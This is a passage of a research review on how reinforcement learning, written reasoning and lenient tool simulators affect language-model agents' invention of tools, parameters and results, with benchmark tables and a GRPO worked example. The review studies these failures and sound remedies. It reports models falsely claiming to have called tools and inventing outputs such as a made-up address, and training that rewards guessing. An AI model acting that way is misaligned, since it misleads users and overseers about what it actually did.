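Ai2's Olmo 3 would allow a more direct test, since its training text is open to search. *Olmo 3* reports testing the instruction-following models on a public function-calling benchmark, and on tasks that required web search or a set of eight functions for finding scientific papers. It also compares two 7-billion-parameter versions trained from the same base model, one with earlier fine-tuning on reasoning examples and one without. The tool-use tests score correct calls and completed tasks. Counting calls to tools outside the list would also measure invention, with little extra work.

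To study interfaces that models recall from memory, researchers could run the package prompts from Spracklen and colleagues on Olmo 3 after each training stage and search the training text for every invented name. Naboulsi's study of false citations tested OLMo 2 after each stage, which shows that the approach is practical. Researchers would need to report refusals and the number of packages named at each stage, and to include solvable tasks that require a package.

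The tests should also include libraries absent from the reinforcement learning tasks. When Atmakuru and Goyal tested Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 4B on facts, recall of false statements generally rose early in training, even for questions outside the training set, and then levelled off. They attribute the early rise to sharpening, in which reinforcement learning concentrates probability on answers the model was already likely to give. An invented package name that the base model is already likely to produce could become more common in the same way, even if no reward reinforced it.

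## Reinforcement learning runs in which tool invention was measured

A few research teams have measured how a model handled missing tools before and after they trained it with reinforcement learning. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest change. The model mishandled about a third of requests that needed a missing tool before training and nine in ten afterwards.

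Yin and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model from Alibaba, and copied the training recipe of the ReCall agent. The tasks came from SynTool, a synthetic dataset in which each task supplies some tools and a question that takes several calls to answer. The model wrote out its reasoning, called tools, read the results and continued. Its reward depended on the outcome, and the training algorithm, GRPO, reinforced attempts that scored above the average for the same task. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for about 1,200 steps.

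SimpleToolHalluBench, a benchmark built to test the checkpoints, covers 296 tools, with two requests for each. In the no-tool test, the prompt lists no tools and the user asks for one by name, such as `get_restaurant_address`. In the distractor test, the prompt lists one irrelevant tool, and the user describes a task without naming the tool it needs. The right response in both tests is to point out that the tool is missing. The table gives the share of answers that another model, DeepSeek-R1, marked as hallucinations, along with the reward on held-out SynTool tasks.

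| Model | No tool listed | Irrelevant tool listed | SynTool reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| After reinforcement learning without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| After reinforcement learning with written reasoning (ReCall) | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| ReCall with a warning in the prompt | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| ReCall after preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

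In a separate run, Yin and colleagues trained the same starting model only on GSM8K, a set of school math problems that involve no tools. Both failure rates rose again over about 400 steps, so the effect does not depend on training on tool use.

The original model already made this kind of error. Asked to use `get_restaurant_address`, it claimed to have done so and gave the address "123 Delicious St, Foodville". The version trained on mathematics made the same false claim with a different made-up address. Reinforcement learning therefore amplified an existing error. Because the starting model was instruction-tuned, the experiment can't show how much of the initial 34.8 percent came from pretraining and how much from instruction tuning.

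A general loss of ability to follow instructions doesn't explain the rise. ReCall's score fell only slightly, from 62.4 to 59.8 percent on IFEval, a test of simple instructions, and from 60.8 to 59.4 on ComplexBench, which combines several constraints. Although the model became much worse at detecting when it lacked a tool, it became better at using the tools it had, and its score for multi-turn tool use on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) rose from 13.6 to 23.5.

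### The effect of written reasoning

The study's most informative comparison is between the two reinforcement learning runs on SynTool. They used the same data, reward function, optimiser and settings, but only one required the model to write out its reasoning before acting. The failure rate in the no-tool test rose by 55.4 percentage points in the run with that step and by 6.6 points in the run without it. Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is most closely associated with the reasoning step rather than with reinforcement learning in general.

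But the model that wrote out its reasoning also gained much more reward during training, 0.23 against 0.06 for the other model. For each 0.01 of reward gained, failures in the no-tool test rose by about 2.4 points with reasoning and 1.1 without. In the distractor test, they rose by 2.0 and 1.5 points, although the reasoning model's failure rate could not go above 100 percent. Some of the gap between the runs may therefore reflect how much training had changed each model. A fairer comparison would use the checkpoint at which the reasoning model's reward had reached 0.28.

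The smaller increase, from 34.8 to 41.4 percent, could be sampling error, since it was measured on only 296 requests. The experiment gives good evidence that this training produced far more failures with written reasoning than without it, but only weak evidence that training without reasoning increased failures at all.

Sometimes a model reasons correctly and then ignores its own conclusion. In *StateAlign*, Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B requests that left out a value the tool needed. The model noted the missing value in its reasoning in 95 percent of responses but asked the user for it in only 65 percent. In one case, it decided to ask for a phone number and then called `setup2FA` with the number "+1234567890". This is not an invented API, because the model made up a value for a real parameter.

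The first version of *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, October 2025) claimed a causal relationship between stronger reasoning and tool hallucination. The published version adds the instruction-following tests and the run without written reasoning, but mostly describes an association. That caution makes sense for reasoning, which the experiment doesn't fully separate from the amount of learning. It is less necessary for the training as a whole. The researchers gave one model the same no-tool test before and after training, so either the training or chance caused the rise. Chance is an unlikely explanation for a 55-point rise, even though Santillana's two runs of one recipe differed by 18 points on a similar measure.

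Yin and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the model by comparing its internal activations before and after training, on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. After the mathematics training, similarity stayed above 0.9 for mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 in some layers for tool requests, which suggests damage specific to tools. After the SynTool training, similarity fell to about 0.86 to 0.88 for both kinds of input, although that model failed nearly every tool request. The size of the internal change therefore doesn't correspond to the failure rate, and the analysis remains correlational.

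### What the benchmark counts as a failure

SimpleToolHalluBench tests models on listed tools rather than interfaces recalled from memory. Every request needs a tool that the model doesn't have, so no correct call exists. This fixes g, the share of gaps in the formula above, at 1, so the results depend only on guessing, catching mistakes and habits from training. They can show that reinforcement learning made a model more likely to act without the right tool, but not whether it changed the model's knowledge of real libraries or would make the model invent more package names.

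The no-tool test also encourages the error, because the user names the missing tool. A model that calls `get_restaurant_address` has accepted the user's false assumption that the tool is available, rather than made up the name itself. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning may make models more sensitive to such wording. In its experiments, agents learned to associate superficial features of a prompt with particular tools, and search-related cues raised unnecessary search calls on mathematics tasks by up to 39.2 percent. Code-related cues had no such effect, apparently because the agent had not learned the code task well. If ReCall learned a similar association, naming a tool may trigger a call that a plain description of the task would not.

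The judge's instructions are also broad. An answer counts as a hallucination if it calls the missing tool, claims the tool exists, makes up a replacement or simply answers the question. The "Foodville" answer contains no call, so a harness would have logged no tool call. By the definitions used here, it is a false claim about tool use, not an invented API. ReCall's reply to a request for a bank transfer is closer to an invention because it includes a Python call to the missing `transfer_money`.

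In the distractor test, calling the irrelevant tool also counts as a failure. In one example from Yin and colleagues, the request was to change a project's end date, but the only listed tool was `adjust_vehicle_route`. The model trained on mathematics called that tool and passed the project's identifier as the route name. Yin and colleagues don't separate such misuse of real tools from calls to nonexistent ones, so the 100 percent failure rate could include few invented tools.

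The distractor prompts for reasoning models also included an instruction to think first and then call functions if needed, while those for the other models left out the thinking step. This may explain some of the difference between the models in this test. The rise from 34.8 to 90.2 percent in the no-tool test does not have this problem, because every model received the same prompt, "You are a helpful assistant".

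### Whether training rewarded declining

Every SynTool task is solvable with the tools it supplies, and every GSM8K problem has an answer, so declining would never have earned a reward in either run. Kalai and colleagues argue that this kind of grading favours guessing. The grading can't fully explain the rise in tool invention, because the run without written reasoning used the same reward and showed a much smaller rise.

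Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) tested the role of this reward more directly in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They used PPO, an older relative of GRPO, to train two base models (Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B) and two instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1 point and anything else earned 0.

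The researchers then gave the models problems with no answer, most of them made by removing or changing information in real problems. One problem gives the average of a list of consecutive integers after one number has been erased, but not where the list starts. A model trained in the standard way assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37. This error resembles an invented parameter because the model filled a gap with something plausible and carried on.

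Standard training reduced refusals in all four models, even though the prompt told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30 percent of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8 percent afterwards.

In a second set of runs, Song and colleagues replaced 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which they rewarded only the answer "I don't know". The table shows the share of unanswerable word problems that each model refused after training.

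| Starting model | Standard training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 1% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (base) | 0% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% |

The smallest model needed 30 percent unanswerable problems before it learned to decline reliably. For the other three, a small change to the training tasks had a very large effect, even with the same starting model and algorithm. This is strong evidence that training which never rewards declining makes models decline less, at least in mathematics. Accuracy usually fell by 0 to 5 percentage points, and by 10 on one small set of competition problems.

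The new training also made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refuse 99 percent of a set of unanswerable factual questions, compared with 9 percent after standard training. But Song and colleagues did not test factual questions that have answers, so the model may have learned to refuse unfamiliar questions in general. For an agent, that would mean declining to use tools it has.

Lu and colleagues come closest to running this experiment on tool use. They edited recorded tool conversations to create five kinds of training situations: the model can act immediately, must ask the user for a value, must look up a value, must decline because no suitable tool exists, or should stop because the task is finished. Situations that required declining made up 6.5 percent of the new training set, compared with an estimated 1.3 percent of ToolMind, one of the datasets it came from. The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B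 on SimpleToolHalluBench and on BFCL's multi-turn tasks.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Failures, no tool | Failures, irrelevant tool | BFCL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 59.8% | 28.2% | 45.5% |
| GRPO on ToolMind | 63.3% | 37.2% | 47.2% |
| GRPO on the edited situations | 55.6% | 26.6% | 51.9% |
| Rewards over several steps, edited situations | 62.2% | 30.3% | 53.0% |
| Full StateAlign method | 56.1% | 25.0% | 55.2% |

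Ordinary GRPO on ToolMind also increased failures, but by at most 9 points rather than 55. Qwen3-8B also writes out its reasoning, so combining written reasoning with reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a jump like ReCall's. Lu and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights for 400 steps, which may have limited the change.

After GRPO on the edited situations, failures were slightly below their starting level. But the edits changed more than the number of cases that required declining, and differences of three or four points could be chance. The results also depended on how the reward worked. When Lu and colleagues used the edited situations in short interactions and rewarded only the outcome, failures in both tests were slightly higher than before training. The same happened with the 4-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. Including a few examples of declining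 in the training data therefore does not reliably reduce these failures.

*ToolRL* (2025) also shows that the reward matters. Its experiments trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO under rewards that divided the credit for a tool call differently. BFCL includes requests that none of the listed functions can serve, where the model should make no call. The model handled 56.44 percent of these correctly with the original reward, but only 24.84 percent with a more fine-grained one. With either reward, it recognised every request for which a listed function was relevant. Reinforcement learning therefore has no single effect on invented tools. Even the direction of the effect varies, since calls to nonexistent tools became rarer in *ToolRLA*, as described earlier.

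### Repairing the model afterwards

Yin and colleagues tried two repairs on ReCall. In one, they told the model in the prompt not to use tools it had not been given, which hardly helped. They take this to mean that the behaviour is too deeply ingrained for a prompt to correct, but their example prompt was a weak test because the warning came after a statement that the model had a set of tools, an empty list of those tools and long instructions for making a call.

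The other repair was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. When the necessary tool was missing, the better answer was to admit it and the worse one was to make up the tool and its output. In other pairs, the better answer was a correct call and the worse one a needless refusal, to keep the model from becoming too passive. DPO reversed about 60 percent of the rise in failures on both tests, but it also removed nearly half of the reward that ReCall had gained. The repaired model still failed more often than the original one, and still earned more reward on SynTool.

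Yin and colleagues infer from this that reducing hallucination unavoidably makes a model less useful. Two repairs of one model can't establish that, and Lu and colleagues' results contradict it. Their full method adds a second training signal to the reward. This signal scores each word the model writes by how much better the word fits the current situation than a paired situation that calls for a different action. Trained this way, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed on 15.7 percent of the no-tool requests, down from 72.6, and on 42.6 percent of the distractor requests, down from 98.8. Its BFCL score rose from 8.0 to 26.1 percent. This model started out poor at using tools, so it had a lot of room to improve on both measures. But IBM's Granite-4.2-8B, which was much better at using tools, also improved on both, and its no-tool failures fell from 20.8 to 10.5 percent.

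*Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* (2025) also reports fewer tool hallucinations and better task results. Its method, Relign, lets the model put off using a tool, ask the user for clarification or choose a different tool. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) lists several comparable methods for factual questions, including *TruthRL* and one that checks each statement in an answer and turns the results into rewards.

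### Distilled models and thinking modes

Yin and colleagues also tested eight pairs of released models or settings. In two pairs, the second model was one of the R1-Distill models described earlier. In two others, they compared a single model with its thinking mode on and off. In the remaining four, they compared an instruction-tuned model with a reasoning model from the same family.

| Comparison | Failures, no tool | Failures, irrelevant tool |
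|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 34.8% → 74.3% | 54.7% → 78.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.5% → 96.3% | 99.7% → 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off and on | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, Instruct and Thinking | 3.4% → 29.4% | 24.0% → 32.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, Instruct and Thinking | 3.7% → 6.1% | 23.3% → 30.7% |
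| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
| Kimi-K2, Instruct and Thinking | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |

The reasoning version failed more often in all 16 comparisons, but the increase varied a lot and was at most 9 points in the three largest models.

The pairs also provide different evidence about training. Switching on a thinking mode leaves the weights unchanged, so any effect comes from writing out the reasoning, not from further training. For Qwen3-8B in the no-tool test, the effect was four more failures out of 296. The distilled models were not trained from the models they are compared with. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, not Meta's instruction-tuned version, as the starting point of R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The distilled model therefore didn't receive Meta's tuning, including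 any training in when to decline, and it had no reinforcement learning of its own.

The amount of reasoning may affect hallucination less in newer models. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested models on questions about a simulated grid world whose true state the testers knew. GPT-5.5 hallucinated on 4.8 to 5.0 percent of the questions at every reasoning setting, including no reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 7.2 percent without thinking to 8.1 percent with the most thinking. Most of the increase came from questions about cause and effect, where its rate rose from 19.7 to 27.1 percent. These questions don't involve tools, so the results only indirectly challenge Yin and colleagues' conclusion.

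The benchmark's rates for Qwen3-8B differ widely between two studies. In the no-tool test, Yin and colleagues measured a failure rate of 5.4 percent with thinking on, while Lu and colleagues measured 59.8 percent. In the distractor test the order reversed, with 56.8 percent for Yin and colleagues and 28.2 percent for Lu and colleagues. The two teams used different judge models, and Lu and colleagues capped responses at 2,048 tokens, including the reasoning. A stricter judge alone would not explain the reversal. The two studies' no-tool figures for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were much closer, at 62.5 and 72.6 percent. Until someone explains the discrepancy, only comparisons within one study are safe.

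### Factual errors outside tool use

Evidence on factual questions is more divided. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, an earlier version of *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, conclude from released models that reinforcement learning for reasoning increases hallucination, but most of the reasoning models in their main comparison were distilled. However, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three of their hallucination tests. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, o1 scored 62.4 percent and GPT-4o scored 59.0 percent.

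One of the three tests may not have measured hallucination in some models. It asked the model which of two answers was correct, so random guessing would score about 50 percent. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 11.6 percent, which is too low to be explained by ignorance or carelessness with facts. More likely, it often failed to give its choice in the expected form.

Li and Ng also offer a theoretical explanation for the effect. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, any other earns 0, and the model answers correctly with probability p. The variance of the learning signal is then proportional to p(1 − p), which shrinks towards zero as p gets small, although Li and Ng describe it as extremely high. The variance relative to the square of the average signal, (1 − p)/p, does grow, and reaches 99 when p is 1 percent. Learning is then slow and erratic, and they argue that the model must keep trying varied answers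 to find one that earns a reward, which allows false ones. They also show that a model fully committed to a wrong answer gets no signal that would move it away. This last result explains how reinforcement learning can fail to correct an error, but not how it would create one.

Their own training run aimed instead to reduce hallucination. They added a reward for each sentence of reasoning that the supplied evidence supported and a penalty for each one it contradicted. Training the base model Qwen2.5-7B this way raised its share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 38.2 to 58.4 percent and its GSM8K score from 65.2 to 89.5. As with Lu and colleagues' method, reasoning improved and hallucinations fell once the reward covered both.

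Yao and colleagues found that the effect on factual accuracy depended on the sequence of training stages. Four models trained with supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples and then reinforcement learning were more accurate on factual questions than their non-reasoning counterparts. For instance, DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered 28.5 percent of SimpleQA, a difficult set of short factual questions, compared with 23.8 percent for DeepSeek-V3. Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning mostly got worse. A 7-billion-parameter MiMo model had the largest drop, from 45.4 to 15.5 percent on TriviaQA, another set of factual questions. Distilled models also lost accuracy on average.

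DeepSeek-R1 is more accurate than DeepSeek-V3 in Yao and colleagues' tests and less truthful in Li and Ng's. Both results can be right because the tests measure different things. Accuracy is also a poor measure of guessing, since a model that stops saying "I don't know" may get more questions right and more wrong, as o4-mini did in the comparison by Kalai and colleagues. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, treats the effect of the full training sequence on hallucination as unresolved but cites several studies in which reinforcement learning made models abstain less. For models that interpret images, *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) ranked the training methods differently from Yao and colleagues. On four tests of perception, the original model did best, reinforcement learning alone came second, and fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning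 came last.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, describe the experiment needed to settle whether training trades factual reliability for better reasoning. It would start from a common base model and change one specified part of the training while keeping the rest the same. The change would have to improve reasoning and reduce factual reliability, both by more than margins chosen in advance. None of the 58 relevant sources they examined met this standard. They point out that this leaves the trade-off unresolved and doesn't show that it is absent.

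## What a lenient training environment teaches

The training runs described so far changed the tasks, the reward or the use of written reasoning, but none changed how the training environment responded to an invalid call. The reinforcement learning explanation depends heavily on that response. Whether leniency teaches a model to guess depends on how much reward guessing earns compared with looking things up, and on whether the environment hides the error or reports it without a penalty.

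### Grades of leniency

Suppose an agent practises on a simulated AWS and sends `LifecycleHookToken`, the parameter that CodeGemma-7B invented. A strict environment rejects the call, but a lenient one can let it pass in several ways, and many environments combine two or more.

The most permissive environments respond to a call to any tool name. If an agent calls the nonexistent `wipe_disk`, it gets a message that the disk is empty, so the agent in effect decides which tools exist. Other environments check the tool's name but ignore parameters that the tool doesn't declare. Many real services also ignore undeclared parameters, so a faithful simulator of one may have to do the same.

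A simulated tool that makes up output to suit an invalid call hides the error better than a tool that ignores the invalid parameter. If an agent searches for flights with an invented `max_price` parameter and the service ignores it, the results include expensive flights, which gives the agent a chance to notice the mistake. A language model that simulates the service may return only cheap flights, since that is the most plausible reply. Nothing in the exchange then shows that the parameter doesn't exist.

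An environment can also report the error but not penalize it. The agent reads the message, corrects the call and gets the same reward as an agent that got it right the first time. Scoring only the final answer has a similar effect, and it also fails to penalize errors that the agent never corrects, as when it gives up on a failed call and answers from memory. Unlike a concealed error, a visible one shows the model that the name was wrong, and sometimes what the right one is, so training can close the gap in the model's knowledge even if it doesn't discourage guessing.

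Training agents by running real programs is automatically strict to some degree, because Python raises an error for a missing function however the developer designed the environment. Leniency about APIs the agent recalls from memory therefore usually means that errors carry no penalty or that the tests never run the faulty line. Developers use simulators when the real system is slow, expensive or risky to call, as with cloud services and business software. The prompt usually lists those tools, so most of the evidence below concerns listed tools rather than recalled APIs.

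### A worked example with GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind several of the runs in the last section, compares a group of rollouts (practice attempts) at the same task. Each rollout m earns a total reward R_m, and its advantage is

A_m = (R_m − R̄) / (σ + ε)

where R̄ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *PhGPO*, use this formula to train agents on long sequences of tool calls. Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in rollouts with a positive advantage and less likely to repeat what it did in the others, with a limit on how far one update can go. In the basic version the whole rollout shares one advantage, so an invented call in the middle of a successful rollout becomes more likely as well.

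In this illustrative example, a model makes eight attempts at a task that needs a parameter whose name it doesn't know. It guesses the name wrong in four attempts and looks it up in the other four, two of which run out of turns. A finished task earns a reward of 1 and an unfinished one earns 0.

If the simulator accepts guesses, six of the eight rollouts succeed. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +0.58 and each failure has −1.73. All four guesses succeed, so each gets +0.58. The four rollouts that look up the name average −0.58 because two of them fail.

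| Illustrative environment | Guessing succeeds | Looking up succeeds | Average advantage of guessing | Average advantage of looking up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts guesses | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| Rejects guesses | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| Accepts guesses, with enough turns for everyone | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects guesses, but a corrected call succeeds | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | +0.58 | −0.58 |

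When all eight rollouts succeed, every advantage is zero, so the task doesn't change how often the model guesses instead of looking things up. In that case, leniency leaves guessing uncorrected but doesn't reward it. Leniency rewards guessing only where guessing succeeds more often than checking, for instance because looking things up uses scarce turns or often fails.

However, even a very small penalty for looking things up can be enough to favor guessing. Suppose that every attempt succeeds, but those that look things up lose 0.05 for the extra turn. The guesses earn 1.00 and the others 0.95. The standard deviation is only 0.025, and dividing by it produces advantages of +1 and −1, larger than when half the lookups failed. Some versions of GRPO avoid this. *CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaces the standard deviation with 1 to make training more stable. The advantages here would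 then be only +0.025 and −0.025, and those in the table's first row would shrink from 0.58 to 0.25 with the same signs.

The last row of the table shows that rejecting bad calls isn't always enough to discourage guessing. Boto3's error message lists the permitted parameters, so a failed guess can be the quickest way to find them. An agent trained this way learns to guess first and then correct itself. That is harmless with a local library that rejects bad parameters, but not with a service that ignores them and acts on the rest of the request.

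A penalty for each rejected call makes GRPO favour looking up only if the penalty exceeds the difference between the success rates of guessing and looking up. In the last row, guessing earns 1 minus the penalty and looking up earns 0.5 on average, so the penalty has to exceed 0.5.

Strict environments can also fail to correct a model that guesses every time. If all eight rollouts guess and all eight fail, the advantages are again zero because no rollout did better than the others. Li and colleagues note that groups of uniformly poor rollouts weaken GRPO's learning signal when an agent has many tools to choose from. A model that never looks anything up may therefore need worked examples of doing so before it can learn from a strict environment.

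### How simulators treat invalid calls

Developers train on simulated tools mainly because using or building real ones at the scale of training is impractical. *GTM* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a web search typically takes two or three seconds and that search services limit requests per minute, while reinforcement learning may need millions of requests. Its simulator is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that reads a tool's description and writes the tool's response. CM2's developers used a simulator because they had recorded conversations involving more than 5,000 tools but no working version of any of them.

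Some simulators check each call with an ordinary program before a language model writes anything. The strictest one examined here is Gecko (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which lets agents try out their calls before making them for real. Its rules reject unknown tools, unsupported parameters, missing parameters and values of the wrong type. A language model then looks for errors of meaning, such as "Apple Inc." where a tool expects the stock symbol AAPL.

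*SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar arrangement for 73,883 synthetic tools. A program checks the tool's name, the required parameters and their types, and a language model checks whether the values make sense together and fit the current state of the task. If anything is wrong, the simulator returns an error message and a status code. The program's listed checks don't cover undeclared parameters, which is the error in `LifecycleHookToken`, so the language model may have to catch those.

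In CM2, whether an invalid call gets an error depends almost entirely on a language model. If the agent's call exactly matches one in the recorded conversation, the simulator replays the recorded response. Otherwise a language model writes one, using the tool's schema and some recorded calls as examples. It is instructed to return a brief error message when arguments are invalid or missing, without advice on how to fix them, but also to adapt a recorded result when the arguments resemble those in an example. Both instructions apply to a call with one invented parameter among several correct ones.

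The reward in CM2 can make up for some of the simulator's leniency. Another language model fills in a checklist for each turn of the conversation, and an item may require that the agent called a certain tool with the correct parameter. An agent that invented a parameter could fail that item even if the simulator accepted it. But errors mostly go unpenalized, because the checklist ignores how many calls the agent made and at which step it met each requirement, as long as it met them by the end of the turn.

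PhGPO's simulator may be the most lenient of the group. A language model receives the tool's name, description and arguments and returns what Li and colleagues call "a plausible response". They describe no check of the arguments against the tool's schema. If the simulator fails, the system can use prepared outputs instead. The reward for each step is +0.5 if the simulated output contains no error and -0.5 for an error, a timeout or badly formatted arguments. If an agent could write its own calls, a plausible reply to an invented parameter would therefore earn it one point more than an error message.

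But PhGPO's agents choose each tool from a fixed list, and then choose one of the recorded argument patterns for that tool. For the benchmark Toolathlon, they have 618 tools and 1,250 patterns to choose from. Because the agents can't invent tools or patterns, PhGPO's results don't show whether leniency teaches guessing. The same simulator and reward could reward invention directly if a developer used them to train an ordinary language model agent, which writes its own calls.

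GTM instead uses a language model trained to be strict. Ren and colleagues took valid calls and introduced four kinds of error: a value of the wrong type, a missing parameter, a nonexistent parameter and a value that makes no sense. They paired each faulty call with a suitable error message and trained GTM on the pairs. The four kinds don't include calls to nonexistent tools, so the harness would have to catch those.

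| Simulator | How it checks a call | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Gecko | A program rejects unknown tools and unsupported parameters, then a language model checks meaning | None so far, since agents use it to refine their calls |
| SynthTools | A program checks tool names, required parameters and types, then a language model checks the rest | Mid-training |
| GTM | A language model trained on faulty calls | Reinforcement learning |
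| CM2 | A language model with instructions to return errors | Reinforcement learning |
| PhGPO | A language model with instructions to be plausible | Reinforcement learning with ready-made calls |

### How often they let bad calls through

A program that compares names with a list should catch every nonexistent one, and Gecko's rules caught all the formal errors in a test on simple function calls. The language model that checked meaning caught 63 to 71 percent of errors in meaning, depending on the model used. Correct calls always passed. Gecko should therefore reject almost every invented parameter from an agent training in it, but it could often accept an invented value for a real parameter.

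Simulators without such rules are less reliable. Ren and colleagues tested GTM and ten general-purpose models on faulty calls of the four kinds. GTM detected 95.3 percent of them and also gave a helpful error message for 86.1 percent. The general-purpose models, with up to 20 billion parameters, detected between 77 and 91 percent, so if used as simulators without further training, they would have let through roughly a tenth to a quarter of the faulty calls. But the model that detected 91 percent gave acceptable responses to only 3 percent of valid calls. These are small models from 2024 and 2025, and larger ones would probably do better. Ren and colleagues don't report a separate figure for nonexistent parameters.

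The SynthTools simulator was better at rejecting invalid calls than at answering valid ones. It responded correctly to 95.9 percent of calls that broke the tool's schema, 83.6 percent of calls that broke another documented rule, and 82.5 percent of valid calls, or 86.2 percent overall. Another language model graded the responses, and it had agreed with known or hand-checked answers 97 percent of the time.

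The simulator accepted a call it should have rejected in about 1.4 percent of all its responses, or 10 percent of its mistakes. It more often rejected a valid call with a made-up error, which happened in about 8 percent of all responses and accounted for 58.3 percent of the mistakes. Castellani and colleagues regard this imbalance as favourable because their system can retry after a false rejection, whereas a false acceptance would enter the training data. In reinforcement learning without retries, false rejections also do harm. If an agent looks up the right parameter, uses it and still gets an error, the failed rollout makes it less likely to look things up next time.

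Some responses are hard to classify as strict or lenient. In one of Castellani and colleagues' examples, an agent asked for a regulation with the made-up identifier `INVALID-REG-999`. The simulator returned a success status, with a message in the data that the identifier was invalid. An agent that read the message would learn of its mistake, but the call would count as a success if the reward were based on the status code.

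In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on larger models, asking seven leading ones to predict what a tool would return and how it would change the stored data. They took 400 calls from 167 simulated environments and ran the tools' code to get the right answers. For the calls that should fail, all seven models correctly left the data unchanged, and six reproduced the error message exactly in 80 to 95 percent of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 15 percent because it returned the message without the formatting structure around it.

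This is encouraging but weak evidence. Only 20 of the 400 calls were supposed to fail, and a perfect score on 20 calls is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14 percent. Those calls failed under the tool's own logic and may not have included invented names. The models could also read the tool's code and current data, whereas the simulators in CM2 and PhGPO work from schemas, descriptions and examples.

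The models did much worse on calls that should change the data, predicting the resulting state correctly for only 10 to 23 percent of them and almost never when a call changed five or more items. When a call changed at least three items, more than half of the wrong state predictions from four of the models came with exactly the right feedback. Mistakes like these can make a simulator lenient or unfair. If a simulated shop reports an order as cancelled but keeps it open in its records, it may reject a correct refund request several steps later, or accept a second cancellation that the real shop would refuse.

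### Experiments that change the environment

Ren and colleagues ran an experiment close to the comparison of strict and lenient training proposed earlier, though for a different purpose. They wanted to know whether agents could learn as much from GTM as from real tools, so they trained the same model with each and tested both versions on the real tools.

With a web search tool, both versions started from a score of 0.328. The version trained on simulated searches was ahead early on, at 0.381 against 0.341 after 20 steps, but it peaked at 0.418, while the one trained on real searches peaked at 0.424. Each training step took about a sixth as long with the simulator.

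The results were worse with a document retrieval tool unlike anything in GTM's training data. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on the real tool brought its accuracy to 0.417. With the simulator alone, accuracy peaked at 0.341 after about 40 steps and then collapsed, which Ren and colleagues attribute to accumulating errors. A third version was trained for 30 steps with the simulator and then 70 with the real tool, and it matched the version trained only on the real tool. Starting with 30 steps in an imperfect environment therefore did no lasting harm to accuracy.

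These runs do not isolate the effect of leniency, because the simulated and real tools differed in the content of their responses as well as in how they treated errors. Ren and colleagues also gave GTM the correct answers to the training questions, so a poor search query may still have brought back the right information. This leniency towards bad queries may explain some of the fast early progress. The study also measured only task scores, so an agent that scored 0.418 could have made many more invalid calls than one that scored 0.424, provided it recovered from them.

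Their last experiment is closer to recalled interfaces, because the agent wrote code. It had to rewrite CUDA kernels, small programs for graphics processors, to make them run faster. After further training on this task, GTM was 90.65 percent accurate at predicting whether a kernel would compile. After 40 steps of training with the real compiler, the agent produced correct code at least as fast as the standard version for 8 percent of the test tasks, compared with 5 percent when it trained with GTM. A kernel that calls a nonexistent function won't compile, but Ren and colleagues don't report how often this happened in either run.

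Researchers have switched off an environment's strictness while keeping everything else the same, but not during training. When Zhang and colleagues removed the argument checks from Gecko, accuracy fell by 1.5 percent, with the model's weights unchanged. This shows that strict feedback helps an agent correct its calls before they reach a real service (the term c in the formula above). The experiment did not test whether training with that feedback would make the agent guess less.

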